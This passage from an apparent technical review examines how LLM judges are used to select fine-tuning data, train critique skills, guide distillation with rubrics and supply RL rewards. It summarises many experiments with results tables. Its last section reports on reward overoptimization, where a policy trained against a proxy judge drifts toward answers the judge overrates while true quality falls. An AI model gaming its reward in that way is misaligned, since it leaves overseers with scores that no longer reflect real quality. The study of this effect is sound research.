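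## Does letting a judge pick the responses improve fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on answers picked by a judge usually beats fine-tuning on answers picked at random, though by less than you would expect from the judge's benchmark scores. A better judge improves results further, but few experiments are large enough to measure that improvement reliably.

### How response selection works

In response selection, a judge ranks several answers to each prompt, and SFT uses only the highest-ranked one. The answers can come from the model being trained or from other, usually stronger, models.

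Meta used this method in 2023 to train its Llama 2 chat models, scoring responses with a reward model. Two years later, DeepSeek sampled reasoning from a partly trained version of DeepSeek-R1 and kept the correct attempts. It checked some answers with rules and had a second model, DeepSeek-V3, compare others with reference solutions.

When there is no reference answer, the judge can compare every pair of answers and award a point for each win. Suppose the pool for the coat question holds Answer A (£35), Answer B (£36 with no working), Answer C, which works through both discounts to reach £36, and Answer D, which leaves out the second discount and gives £40. Across the six pairs, a good judge gives C three wins, B two, A one and D none, so C becomes the training example. If the judge wrongly prefers A to B, C still has the most wins. An error usually changes the training data only when it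 involves the best answer. Ties are common with a weak judge. Half the time, a judge that guessed at random would leave two or three of the four answers tied for first place.

The judge can instead check each answer separately against a rubric of weighted criteria. Answer *k* then scores:

S*ₖ* = Σ *wᵢbᵢₖ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *bᵢₖ* is 1 if answer *k* meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the coat rubric gives 5 points for the right price, 3 for explaining that the second discount applies to the reduced price, and 2 for showing the working. C scores 1, B scores 0.5 and A scores 0.2. A developer can also set a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.6, a pool of only A and B would produce no training example, whereas choosing by win count always produces one, however bad the pool is.

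### How much selection should add

Suppose the quality of the answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, and the judge's scores have a correlation of *r* with quality. An answer that scores one standard deviation above average is then, on average, *r* standard deviations better than average. Choosing the top scorer of *n* answers therefore improves on a random choice by:

gain = *r* × *mₙ*

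*mₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four draws. Picking from four answers with a perfect judge therefore gives an expected gain of 1.03 standard deviations, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gives half that.

Judge benchmarks report accuracy on pairs rather than a correlation, but the same assumptions connect the two. The probability of picking the better of two random answers is:

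*p* = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

With ordinary prompting, GPT-4o averaged 73.6% on the five benchmarks in *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, which corresponds to *r* = 0.68. Crowd comparison raised the average to 80.3%, or *r* = 0.81. These are the expected gains in standard deviations of answer quality:

| Judge | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.6% accurate | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
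| 80.3% accurate | 0.46 | 0.84 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Perfect | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 |

With four answers, the ordinary judge gives a gain of 0.70, and the better judge adds another 0.14. Keeping the ordinary judge but doubling the pool to eight answers adds 0.27. With six answers, the ordinary judge already does slightly better than the better judge with four (0.86 against 0.84).

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent draws from one distribution, that scores and quality are jointly normal, and that benchmark pairs are as hard to judge as pairs from the pool. It describes the quality of the training answers, not the quality of the model trained on them.

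### Why real pools yield less

The assumption about benchmark pairs fails most clearly. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four Llama answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference ratings across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5's scores and the reference ratings were often higher on the same prompts, but that doesn't help a judge choose between answers to one prompt.

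Choosing GPT-5's top scorer captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. In the formula, this share should equal *r*, since the judge gains *r* × *mₙ* and a perfect judge gains *mₙ*. Landesberg's results for five judges on a sample of 500 prompts come close to that prediction:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation, same prompt | Share of possible gain |
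|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The formula therefore works well if *r* is measured across answers to the same prompt. Pairs that are easy to judge inflate *r*. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each of the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though it was no better at choosing among the other four answers.

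Ties account for some of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of pairs, so the choice between them was random. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible gain it achieved from 21.1% to 61.2% on a set of 7,000 pairs, some of them easy. But with four answers and a strict count of the tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer.

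Answers from the same model may be even harder to tell apart. In a pilot with 24 prompts, the judge chose the best of four such answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its picks achieved 2.2% of the possible gain.

Using a judge can also give worse results than using none. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a model wrote four answers to each of 30 factual questions. The judge's choice was right on three questions, the first answer on four, and the most common answer on six. The total rose to eight when the same judge could overrule other choices only if it had certified evidence. The test is too small to rank these methods, but it is a reason to include simple baselines.

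### Crowd Comparative Reasoning: choosing among four models

None of those tests fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers, but Zhang and colleagues did in *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*. They collected four answers to each prompt, from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B. They then selected one answer at random, by how many comparisons it won with GPT-4o as an ordinary judge, or by how many it won when GPT-4o used crowd comparison. Finally, they fine-tuned two small base models on the selected answers.

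For each pair, the two remaining answers served as the crowd. This gave the judge at most four background comparisons. The 80.3% benchmark average came from 16, so the judge was probably less accurate here. The prompts came from LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,000, or from a sample of 10,000 from Tulu 3. The paper doesn't label its two AlpacaEval 2 figures, which are probably the length-corrected and uncorrected win rates.

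| Student | Prompts | Selection | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 (first figure) | AlpacaEval 2 (second figure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | Random | 4.33 | 2.89 | 3.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | Ordinary judge | 4.28 | 2.91 | 3.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | Crowd | 4.53 | 3.02 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | Random | 7.51 | 12.81 | 12.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | Ordinary judge | 7.56 | 19.92 | 17.17 |
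| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | Crowd | 7.63 | 22.23 | 19.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1,000 | Random | 8.06 | 14.52 | 9.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1,000 | Ordinary judge | 7.91 | 14.40 | 9.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1,000 | Crowd | 8.63 | 14.86 | 9.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | Random | 8.36 | 21.39 | 13.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | Ordinary judge | 8.46 | 22.71 | 16.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | Crowd | 8.41 | 23.78 | 17.56 |

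With 10,000 prompts, ordinary selection raised Llama's first AlpacaEval 2 figure by 7.1 points over random choice, and crowd comparison added another 2.3. For Qwen, the two steps added 1.3 and 1.1 points. Ordinary selection therefore accounted for about three-quarters of Llama's total gain and just over half of Qwen's.

Only Llama's 7.1-point gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so at win rates near 20% the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 2 points. The paper reports one result for each combination, so variation between training runs adds to that uncertainty. MT-Bench scores hardly changed, and Qwen scored slightly lower with crowd comparison than with the ordinary judge.

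With 1,000 prompts, both students scored lower on MT-Bench when the ordinary judge picked the responses than when they were picked at random, and almost the same on AlpacaEval 2. Crowd comparison raised Qwen's MT-Bench score to 8.63, higher than any version of Qwen trained on 10,000 prompts. But Qwen's AlpacaEval 2 score rose by less than half a point, and MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the MT-Bench gain may be due to chance.

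Selecting responses may also have partly meant selecting a teacher. If GPT-4o usually preferred one of the four models, the student learned mainly from that model. Training on each model's answers separately would have tested this. GPT-4o was also judging some of its own answers, and a related model usually grades both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the two judges picked different answers, so it isn't clear how many training examples account for the 2.3 points.

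### GraphForge: three ways to choose from one model's attempts

When one model writes every response in the pool, the judge doesn't also choose between teachers. In *GraphForge*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a pool to train an agent for office work. In each task, the agent gets a folder of real files, such as company reports, and must produce a document or spreadsheet based on them. Each criterion in the task's rubric includes instructions for checking the result and an "anchor" that identifies the files the judge should consult.

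The researchers first trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a stronger model's work. The trained model then made up to four attempts at each of 2,000 new tasks. The judge, GLM-5.2, scored the attempts, and the researchers kept tasks where the best valid attempt scored above 0.95. After further checks, 462 tasks remained.

They then trained three copies of the model on one attempt per task. The first copy learned from the attempts the judge ranked highest when given the anchors and instructions, the second from those it ranked highest when given only the rubric text, and the third from attempts chosen at random. The tasks, pools and training budget were the same for all three. The table shows each copy's change in score from the model before this stage. Each benchmark appears twice because the agent ran in two software environments.

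| Benchmark and environment | With anchors | Rubric text only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace-Bench-Lite, Claude Code | +4.0 | +2.5 | +1.1 |
| Workspace-Bench-Lite, Codex | +4.0 | +1.7 | +2.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench II, Claude Code | +1.0 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench II, Codex | +0.9 | 0.0 | −3.1 |
| GDPVal, OpenHands (Elo) | +7.2 | +34.1 | −9.0 |
| GDPVal, Codex (Elo) | +11.0 | +25.3 | −9.5 |

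Over the first four rows, the average change was 2.5 points with anchors, 0.6 with the rubric text alone and 0.1 with random choice. Most of the gain here comes from the better judge, the reverse of the result for Llama. On GDPVal, which rates agents by comparing their work in pairs, the judge without anchors came out ahead, but the 95% confidence intervals extend about 50 Elo points either way and all include zero change.

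Su and colleagues describe random choice as consistently the weakest, but it beat the judge without anchors in two of the six rows. Random choice also benefited somewhat from the better judge, which had already removed tasks without a high-scoring attempt. The comparison therefore measures only the choice between attempts at the same task, and the judge may have added more by filtering the tasks.

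A test of the judge helps explain the small differences. Deleting a worksheet that a criterion relied on lowered that criterion's score by 0.377. Changing rows, numbers or citations lowered it by less than 0.03, not much more than the average change of 0.016 on unrelated criteria. Four attempts by one model are more likely to differ in whether a figure is wrong than in whether a worksheet is missing, and this judge mostly overlooked wrong figures.

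### RubricHub: choosing from more answers

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for about 110,000 questions on medicine, science, writing and other subjects. Several models each drafted a rubric after seeing a sample answer, and the drafts were then merged. Next, a model compared two excellent answers and added criteria that separated them. These criteria help break ties, since a rubric that every good answer passes can't be used to pick the best one.

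GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one if it scored above 0.6. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 30,000 examples chosen this way. Its score rose from 22.8 to 44.4 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and from 5.2 to 34.9 on Arena-Hard. These gains combine the effect of selecting answers with the effect of training on GPT-5.1's answers at all, and the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions.

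In a separate experiment, training on the best of 12 answers per prompt instead of a single answer raised the HealthBench score from 43.6 to 48.8. If this experiment also used the 14B model, as the scores suggest, training on unselected answers added about 21 points and selection added another 5. The average rubric score of the training answers rose much more, from 63.5 to 79.5, but this overstates how much the answers improved, because choosing the highest-scoring answer also favours answers that the grader has overrated.

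The same rubrics were more useful as an RL reward. RL alone raised Qwen3-14B-Base to 66.2 on HealthBench, and RL after fine-tuning on selected answers raised it to 69.3. The RL stage could draw on more prompts, so the gap isn't due to the method alone. Li and colleagues varied the grader during RL but not during response selection. Replacing a 7B grader with a 120B one raised the RL score from 60.3 to 66.2.

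### A better judge or more answers?

Other experiments have measured each option separately, but they only tested the chosen answers and did not train on them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, two judges used rubrics to select answers to medical and science questions. On average, answers chosen from four scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer, and answers chosen from 40 scored 17.2 points higher. The second gain is 2.2 times the first, close to the 2.1 that the formula predicts. The judges and the final grader all scored by rubric, so they should agree more closely than they would on open-ended chat.

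*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* varied the judge and kept the number of answers at eight. Each judge picked a winner through a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared that winner with a reference answer. On creative writing, the judge trained with annotators' comments produced a win rate 7.6 points higher than the judge trained by RL on verdicts. The researchers note that full training runs would be a stronger test.

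Comparing every pair takes six judgments for four answers, 15 for six and 28 for eight. Crowd comparison on four answers could reuse the six ordinary judgments as background for six more. Those 12 judgments, six of them with longer prompts, would take about as much compute as the ordinary judge's 15 on six answers, before counting the compute to generate the two extra answers. The formula gives the two options almost the same gain. A knockout among eight answers needs only seven judgments, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

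Sampling more answers helps only if the judge can tell which are better. With the correlation of 0.27 that Landesberg measured for GPT-5, picking the best of 16 answers would gain 0.48 standard deviations. With the 0.70 measured for GPT-5.2, picking the best of only four would gain 0.72. Improving or replacing a weak judge is therefore more useful than sampling more answers, but with a strong judge, sampling more is probably better.

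### Selecting steps instead of whole answers

An agent's attempt at a task can run to dozens of steps, and a failed attempt may contain many good ones. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, used a judge to recover them. Their data came from an AI agent repairing software, where tests show whether each repair worked. They took 5,000 successful attempts and 5,000 failed ones, and had Claude Sonnet 4 mark the harmful steps in the failures. This cost $660, or about 13 cents per attempt. The training loss for an attempt is:

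L = −Σ *wₜ* log π(*aₜ*|*hₜ*)

Here *aₜ* is the agent's action at step *t*, *hₜ* is everything before it, and *wₜ* is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. A harmful step stays in the context when the student trains on the next step, so the student can learn to recover from an error without learning to make it.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

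| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failed attempts only | 27.7% |
| All 10,000 attempts | 28.5% |
| Successful attempts only | 30.9% |
| All attempts, with harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% |
| All attempts, with harmful steps masked throughout | 29.4% |

Compared with training on all attempts, discarding the failed ones added 2.4 points and masking their harmful steps added 3.7. The judge therefore added 1.3 points beyond what the tests alone achieved. This is close to the 1.1-point average difference between training runs with different random seeds. But masking also added 1.1 points in repeated runs on the failed attempts alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8), which makes a small real effect more likely.

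Much larger is the gain from training on any of these attempts. Even the failures took the student from 7.0% to 27.7%.

Masking steps in the successful attempts as well gave worse results than discarding the failed attempts. On 444 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. Passing the tests is already good evidence that an attempt's steps were sound, and an unreliable judge can remove useful ones. Slinko and colleagues got their best result by using the judge only on attempts that had failed the tests.

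*SRR-Judge* applies a judge to the steps of a web-searching agent. Zhang and colleagues had the agent propose five versions of each step, and their trained judge picked the best. If none scored above 4 out of 5, the judge rewrote the best one. The researchers then discarded attempts with a wrong final answer and fine-tuned the agent on the rest. They compared this with data filtered only by the final answer:

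| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (QwQ-32B) | 5.4 | 23.4 | 46.0 |
| SFT on a stronger model's searches | 12.6 | 31.8 | 52.7 |
| Then one round filtered by final answer | 13.9 | 32.8 | 56.5 |
| Or one round with the judge | 15.1 | 36.5 | 59.7 |
| A second round with the judge | 16.2 | 38.3 | 61.3 |

Filtering by the final answer added 2.0 points on average, and using the judge added another 2.7. The judge also wrote some of the steps, so the 2.7 points can't be attributed to selection alone. More than half of the total improvement came from the stronger model's searches, before the judge selected anything for the agent.

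The judge hurt performance when the agent was much stronger. Using it to guide DeepSeek-V3.1, without further training, lowered scores from 20.7 to 17.0 on BrowseComp, from 50.5 to 44.5 on its Chinese counterpart and from 67.7 to 62.0 on Xbench-DeepSearch. This result is evidence against letting a weaker judge rewrite a stronger model's finished answers, though it may still be able to choose between them.

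### When selection adds nothing

Random choice is also hard to beat when developers select prompts instead of answers. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared five ways of choosing training items by difficulty, and a random sample was consistently competitive and often the best. Training on half the data usually worked about as well as training on all of it. A study that selects both prompts and answers therefore needs a random baseline for each.

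Training on filtered responses may not improve a model even when the filter uses correct labels. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, trained models to rank 30 videos for a user whose choice was known. After SFT, they sampled eight responses per user, kept the first valid one that ranked the chosen video first, and trained the models further on the kept responses. The 1.7B model's ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed about the same (0.225 before and 0.223 after). The 8B model's score fell from 0.237 to 0.211, and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero.

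Some lucky guesses probably passed the filter, since a model choosing the top video at random would succeed at least once in eight attempts for 24% of users. The filter also discarded every response that ranked the right video second, however good its reasoning. RL that gave partial credit for these near misses raised the 8B model to 0.277, while RL that rewarded only a correct first choice left it at 0.232. Tang and colleagues found no such difference at 1.7B, so partial credit may help only models capable enough to learn from near misses.

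## Does training on critiques make a model better at answering?

The RISE-Judge paper claims that judging is a general ability. If so, training a model to judge might also make it better at answering questions. Several experiments in maths and code support this, but the gain depends heavily on the starting model and the baseline.

### Critique fine-tuning

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, used SFT to train models to write critiques, then tested how well they answered questions. The loss is:

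L = −log π(*c*|*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is a question, *y* is an answer that may be wrong, and *c* is a stronger model's critique of that answer. In the coat example, the prompt would contain the question and Answer A, and the target would be a critique explaining that the second discount applies to the reduced price. At test time, the model receives only a question and answers it directly.

The questions and answers came from WebInstruct, a collection taken from educational websites, about two-thirds of it maths. GPT-4o critiqued 50,000 of the answers and judged 56% of them correct. The researchers trained three 7B base models on the critiques and compared them with models trained by ordinary SFT on 50,000 answers. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks:

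| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| SFT on the website answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| SFT on answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The fairest baseline is training on GPT-4o's own answers, because the teacher and the questions are the same. Training on critiques beat it by 3.5, 11.8 and 6.7 points. Length explains little of this gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 when trained only on critiques about as long as ordinary answers. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it scored 52.0, slightly more than with GPT-4o's answers.

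The researchers checked 50 of the critiques by hand and found mistakes in about 20%, including missed errors and correct answers marked as wrong.

### Six hundred critiques of one problem

A follow-up paper, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025), used critiques of solutions to just one maths problem as training data. Ten models each wrote ten solutions, and seven teacher models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, critiqued all 100. Filtering left 600 critiques. For the SFT baseline, the same teachers solved the problem, and the researchers kept 600 correct solutions. The table also includes SFT on a full dataset of 40,900 examples and RL results from an earlier one-problem study.

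| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 17.5 | 27.3 | 27.1 |
| SFT, 600 solutions to one problem | 18.5 | 15.4 | 22.9 | 24.6 |
| SFT, 40,900 examples | 22.2 | 16.5 | 28.9 | 25.8 |
| RL, one problem | 33.8 | 19.0 | 40.2 | – |
| 600 critiques of one problem | 32.8 | 21.7 | 42.2 | 36.0 |

The critiques probably drew out abilities that the models already had, since one problem can't teach a model much maths. The paper explains the result the same way. Some of the gain may come from better use of the expected answer format. Another group evaluated the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B more carefully and scored it at 32.2, which would cut its gain from 14.9 points to 10.0. Llama gained only 4.2 points, and results were mixed for models that were already strong at reasoning. The paper cites evidence that RL with random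 rewards improves Qwen2.5-Math models but not Llama, so a large gain on Qwen alone is weak evidence for any training method.

Filtering didn't remove all the bad critiques. In the training example that the paper prints, the problem asks for a wind speed, and the correct answer is about 12.7 miles per hour. The solution gives 12, and the critique calls it "completely correct" after miscalculating 1,728 × 4 ÷ 256 as 32 instead of 27.

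### Do the critiques teach judgment or leak solutions?

Supporters of training on critiques argue that it helps because it exposes the model to mistakes and gives it more varied text for each question. Another possible explanation is that the critiques contain a stronger teacher's solutions, and the student learns from those. In the one-problem study, for example, the teachers were prompted to supply the correct solution whenever an answer was wrong.

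Leaked solutions probably don't explain the whole gain, because training on the teacher's complete solutions worked worse than training on critiques in both studies. In the one-problem study, it made every model worse than no training. Variety could explain part of the difference, since 600 correct solutions to one problem are much alike. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.2 when the critiqued solutions came from ten models, but 37.6 or 38.7 when they all came from one, depending on which one. Critiques may also pass on a teacher's habits, such as checking each step, which its solutions show less clearly.

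Another group found no advantage in training on critiques over training on a teacher's answers. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 100,000 WebInstruct questions. The student averaged 41.3 on five maths benchmarks before training, 41.5 after training on critiques and 43.7 after training on the teacher's answers. Critiques also did worse than answers for a 3B reasoning model (38.9 against 41.7). The researchers were promoting a competing method, but the result fits the earlier sign that critiques help most when a model has had little fine-tuning.

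Training on critiques can also damage other skills. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the GPT-4o critiques from the original study, its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, fell from 76.9 to 55.6. The original study had reported a small improvement on this test, but for a base model that had never learned to follow instructions.

In their own method, the training prompt contains a question, the student's answer and the teacher's critique, and the student learns to write the teacher's corrected answer. At test time, the prompt contains only the question. Llama 3.1 8B reached 46.9 this way, 3.2 points more than when trained on the teacher's ordinary answers. About 2 of those points come from AMC23, where the lead amounts to four questions out of 40.

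A smaller experiment held the corrected answers fixed and changed only the critiques:

| Critique in the prompt | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for this answer | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Written for a different problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| The same general sentence every time | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |

A leaked solution can't explain these differences, because all three students learned to write the same solutions. The differences are small, though. The relevant critiques beat the general sentence by only 1.5 points on MATH-500, the one large benchmark of the three, and by about one question on AIME24. The result is also about models that read critiques, so it doesn't settle what models learn by writing them.

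The most direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to delete the corrected solutions and final answers from the critiques and train on what remains. Another test is to have the student write its own critiques, which removes the stronger teacher. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compared self-written critiques with critiques by DeepSeek-R1. Both versions of the student solved 7 of 30 competition problems at the first attempt. After critiquing and revising their answers, the version trained on its own critiques solved 10 and the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solved 12. DeepSeek-R1's critiques may therefore have improved revision more than self-written ones did, but they didn't improve first answers more.

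### Practising judgment without a teacher

A model trained with RL on verdicts can't be learning from a teacher's critiques, because it writes its own and is rewarded only for reaching the correct verdict. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) turned 20% of about 23,000 programming problems into exercises where the 4B student had to judge whether a program was correct. Tests determined the correct verdict. The programs it judged came from a model that solved fewer of the problems than the student did. On the other 80%, the student wrote programs and was rewarded for passing tests.

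Qwen3-4B's average over several coding benchmarks was 44.8 before training, 45.7 after ordinary RL and 47.2 with the judging exercises. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 48.0, 49.8 and 51.5. The gain over ordinary RL is only 1.5 to 1.7 points, and Ruan and colleagues also used one of the benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint. On four kinds of logic puzzle that weren't in the training data, the 4B model's gain over ordinary RL was larger, at 4.0 points. They didn't compare the method with SFT.

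More judging practice didn't help. The 4B model averaged 46.2 when half the problems were converted to judging tasks, and 44.5 when all of them were, which is below ordinary RL. The researchers suspect that too much judging makes a model worse at writing complete solutions.

In maths, models trained only to judge solutions did about as well as models trained to solve problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions, with no reward for solving anything. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7B model solved 38.4% of problems, compared with 38.9% for a version trained to solve them, and used about a quarter as many tokens. The 1.5B and 3B models did slightly better when trained to judge than when trained to solve. Unlike the models in *Critique-Coder*, these models judged their own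 latest attempts, so the training examples changed as their mistakes did.

Training a model to judge first and solve afterwards may work better than training it on either alone. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30B Qwen3 model for 145 steps on judging maths solutions, then for 105 steps on solving problems. The model averaged 79.8 on five maths benchmarks, compared with 76.1 for a version trained on solving for all 250 steps, and its answers were over a third shorter.

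These results make it hard to attribute the benefit of judging practice to a leak. The benefit seems to appear while the model writes its answer, because checking a finished answer didn't help. Ruan and colleagues had their 4B model write ten programs per problem and critique each one 64 times, but choosing the program with the most approvals didn't improve the model's score. The original critique fine-tuning study also found that the model's answers got slightly worse when it critiqued and revised them.

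### Guiding each token with a rubric

Critiques suit maths and code because an error there usually has a clear correction. Open-ended answers can be good in many ways, and several methods from 2026 use a rubric to describe what a good answer needs. They apply on-policy distillation to answers instead of judgments, so the student writes an answer and a teacher scores every token.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, gave the rubric to a second copy of the student, which acted as the teacher. As *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can write one, especially with extra information. The loss for an answer of *T* tokens is:

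L = (1/*T*) Σ*ₜ* Σ*ᵥ* *qₜ*(*v*) log[*qₜ*(*v*)/*pₜ*(*v*)]

Here *qₜ*(*v*) is the probability the teacher gives to token *v* at position *t*, and *pₜ*(*v*) is the student's. Both get the question and the answer so far, but only the teacher gets the rubric. Suppose the student has written "The second discount takes 10% off" and favours "£50" as the next token. A teacher whose rubric mentions the reduced price would favour "£40", and training raises the probability the student gives to that token.

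A separate model, trained beforehand, wrote a rubric for each question. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average over six benchmarks, mostly in science:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| SFT | 65.4 |
| RL, with one score from a judge | 69.2 |
| RL, with a judge scoring by rubric | 69.6 |
| Distillation, teacher sees a reference answer | 69.7 |
| Distillation, teacher sees another question's rubric | 70.0 |
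| Distillation, teacher sees this question's rubric | 70.6 |

A rubric for the wrong question produced 4.1 of the 4.7 points gained, so the specific criteria added little. Gu and colleagues suggest the teacher may have used the reference answer to make up for a bad rubric, but their formula gives the teacher only the question and the rubric. One general template for every question also reached 69.9. The student may mostly have learned to answer as if it always had a checklist.

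*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found that on science questions, a rubric shifted the teacher's token probabilities 1.8 times as much as a reference answer did, though a larger shift isn't necessarily more useful. Unlike a reference answer, which favours one way of responding, a rubric allows many.

A critique of the student's own answer gives the teacher more precise information. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), a teacher that had read a critique assigned less probability to the student's continuation just after the error, and more to words that begin a correction. Showing the same teacher the correct solution didn't have this effect. This is evidence against the leak explanation, at least for this kind of training, because the critique added something the solution lacked. Critiques the model wrote itself produced most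 of the gain that better critiques did. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) also used a model's critiques of its own failed answers, and trained the teacher to make better use of them. With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.1 on science questions, compared with 74.9 with an earlier self-distillation method.

Other methods differ in when the teacher helps and what it reads:

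- *OPD Before RL* (2026) starts with distillation from a teacher that sees the rubric, then switches to RL, with a judge scoring answers by the same rubric.
- *RELAY* (2026) runs both at once, adding the distillation loss to the RL loss and later removing the teacher.
- *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the teacher list the errors in a student's maths solution, then uses the list to guide a rewrite.
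- *RISED* (2026) trains agents. Its teacher reads criteria for good attempts, while criteria drawn from bad attempts influence what the agent tries next.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the rubric as an ordinary reward, so it doesn't need the teacher's token probabilities. Its method creates each rubric by comparing the teacher's answers with the student's latest ones. The rubric changes as the student improves so that its criteria still distinguish between the student's answers.

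Bad rubrics are especially risky when the student copies the teacher's probabilities, because the student is then trained to match the teacher's wrong guidance. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) warns of this and describes a safer method, in which the reward determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely and the teacher affects only how much each token's probability changes.

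## What happens when a distilled judge supplies the reward for further training?

Response selection uses a judge once, on answers that already exist. In RL, the policy generates new answers after every update, and each update moves it towards answers the judge scores highly, including those it overrates. A judge can therefore agree with its teacher on ordinary answers and still be a poor source of reward.

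Researchers measured this effect before LLM judges became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6B reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained a policy against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising during training, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With RL, the large model's score followed this curve:

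R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but penalizing movement away from the starting point had only the same effect as stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found a similar rise and fall with DPO, which has no separate reward model.

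### Training three policies on distilled judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used the same design with LLM judges. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, chose gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, partly because it shows its full reasoning. They had it score about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, then trained Qwen3 models on the results.

Students with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned by SFT to write only the score. Others, with up to 8 billion, learned to reproduce the reference judge's trace and then its score. This second group also had a round of RL, with the reward:

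*r* = 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)² / 81

Here *ŝ* is the student's score and *s* is the reference judge's. A score 3 points off still gets a reward of 0.89, and an unusable one gets −1. This stage mainly fixed formatting, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%, so these students' judging ability came mostly from the distilled traces.

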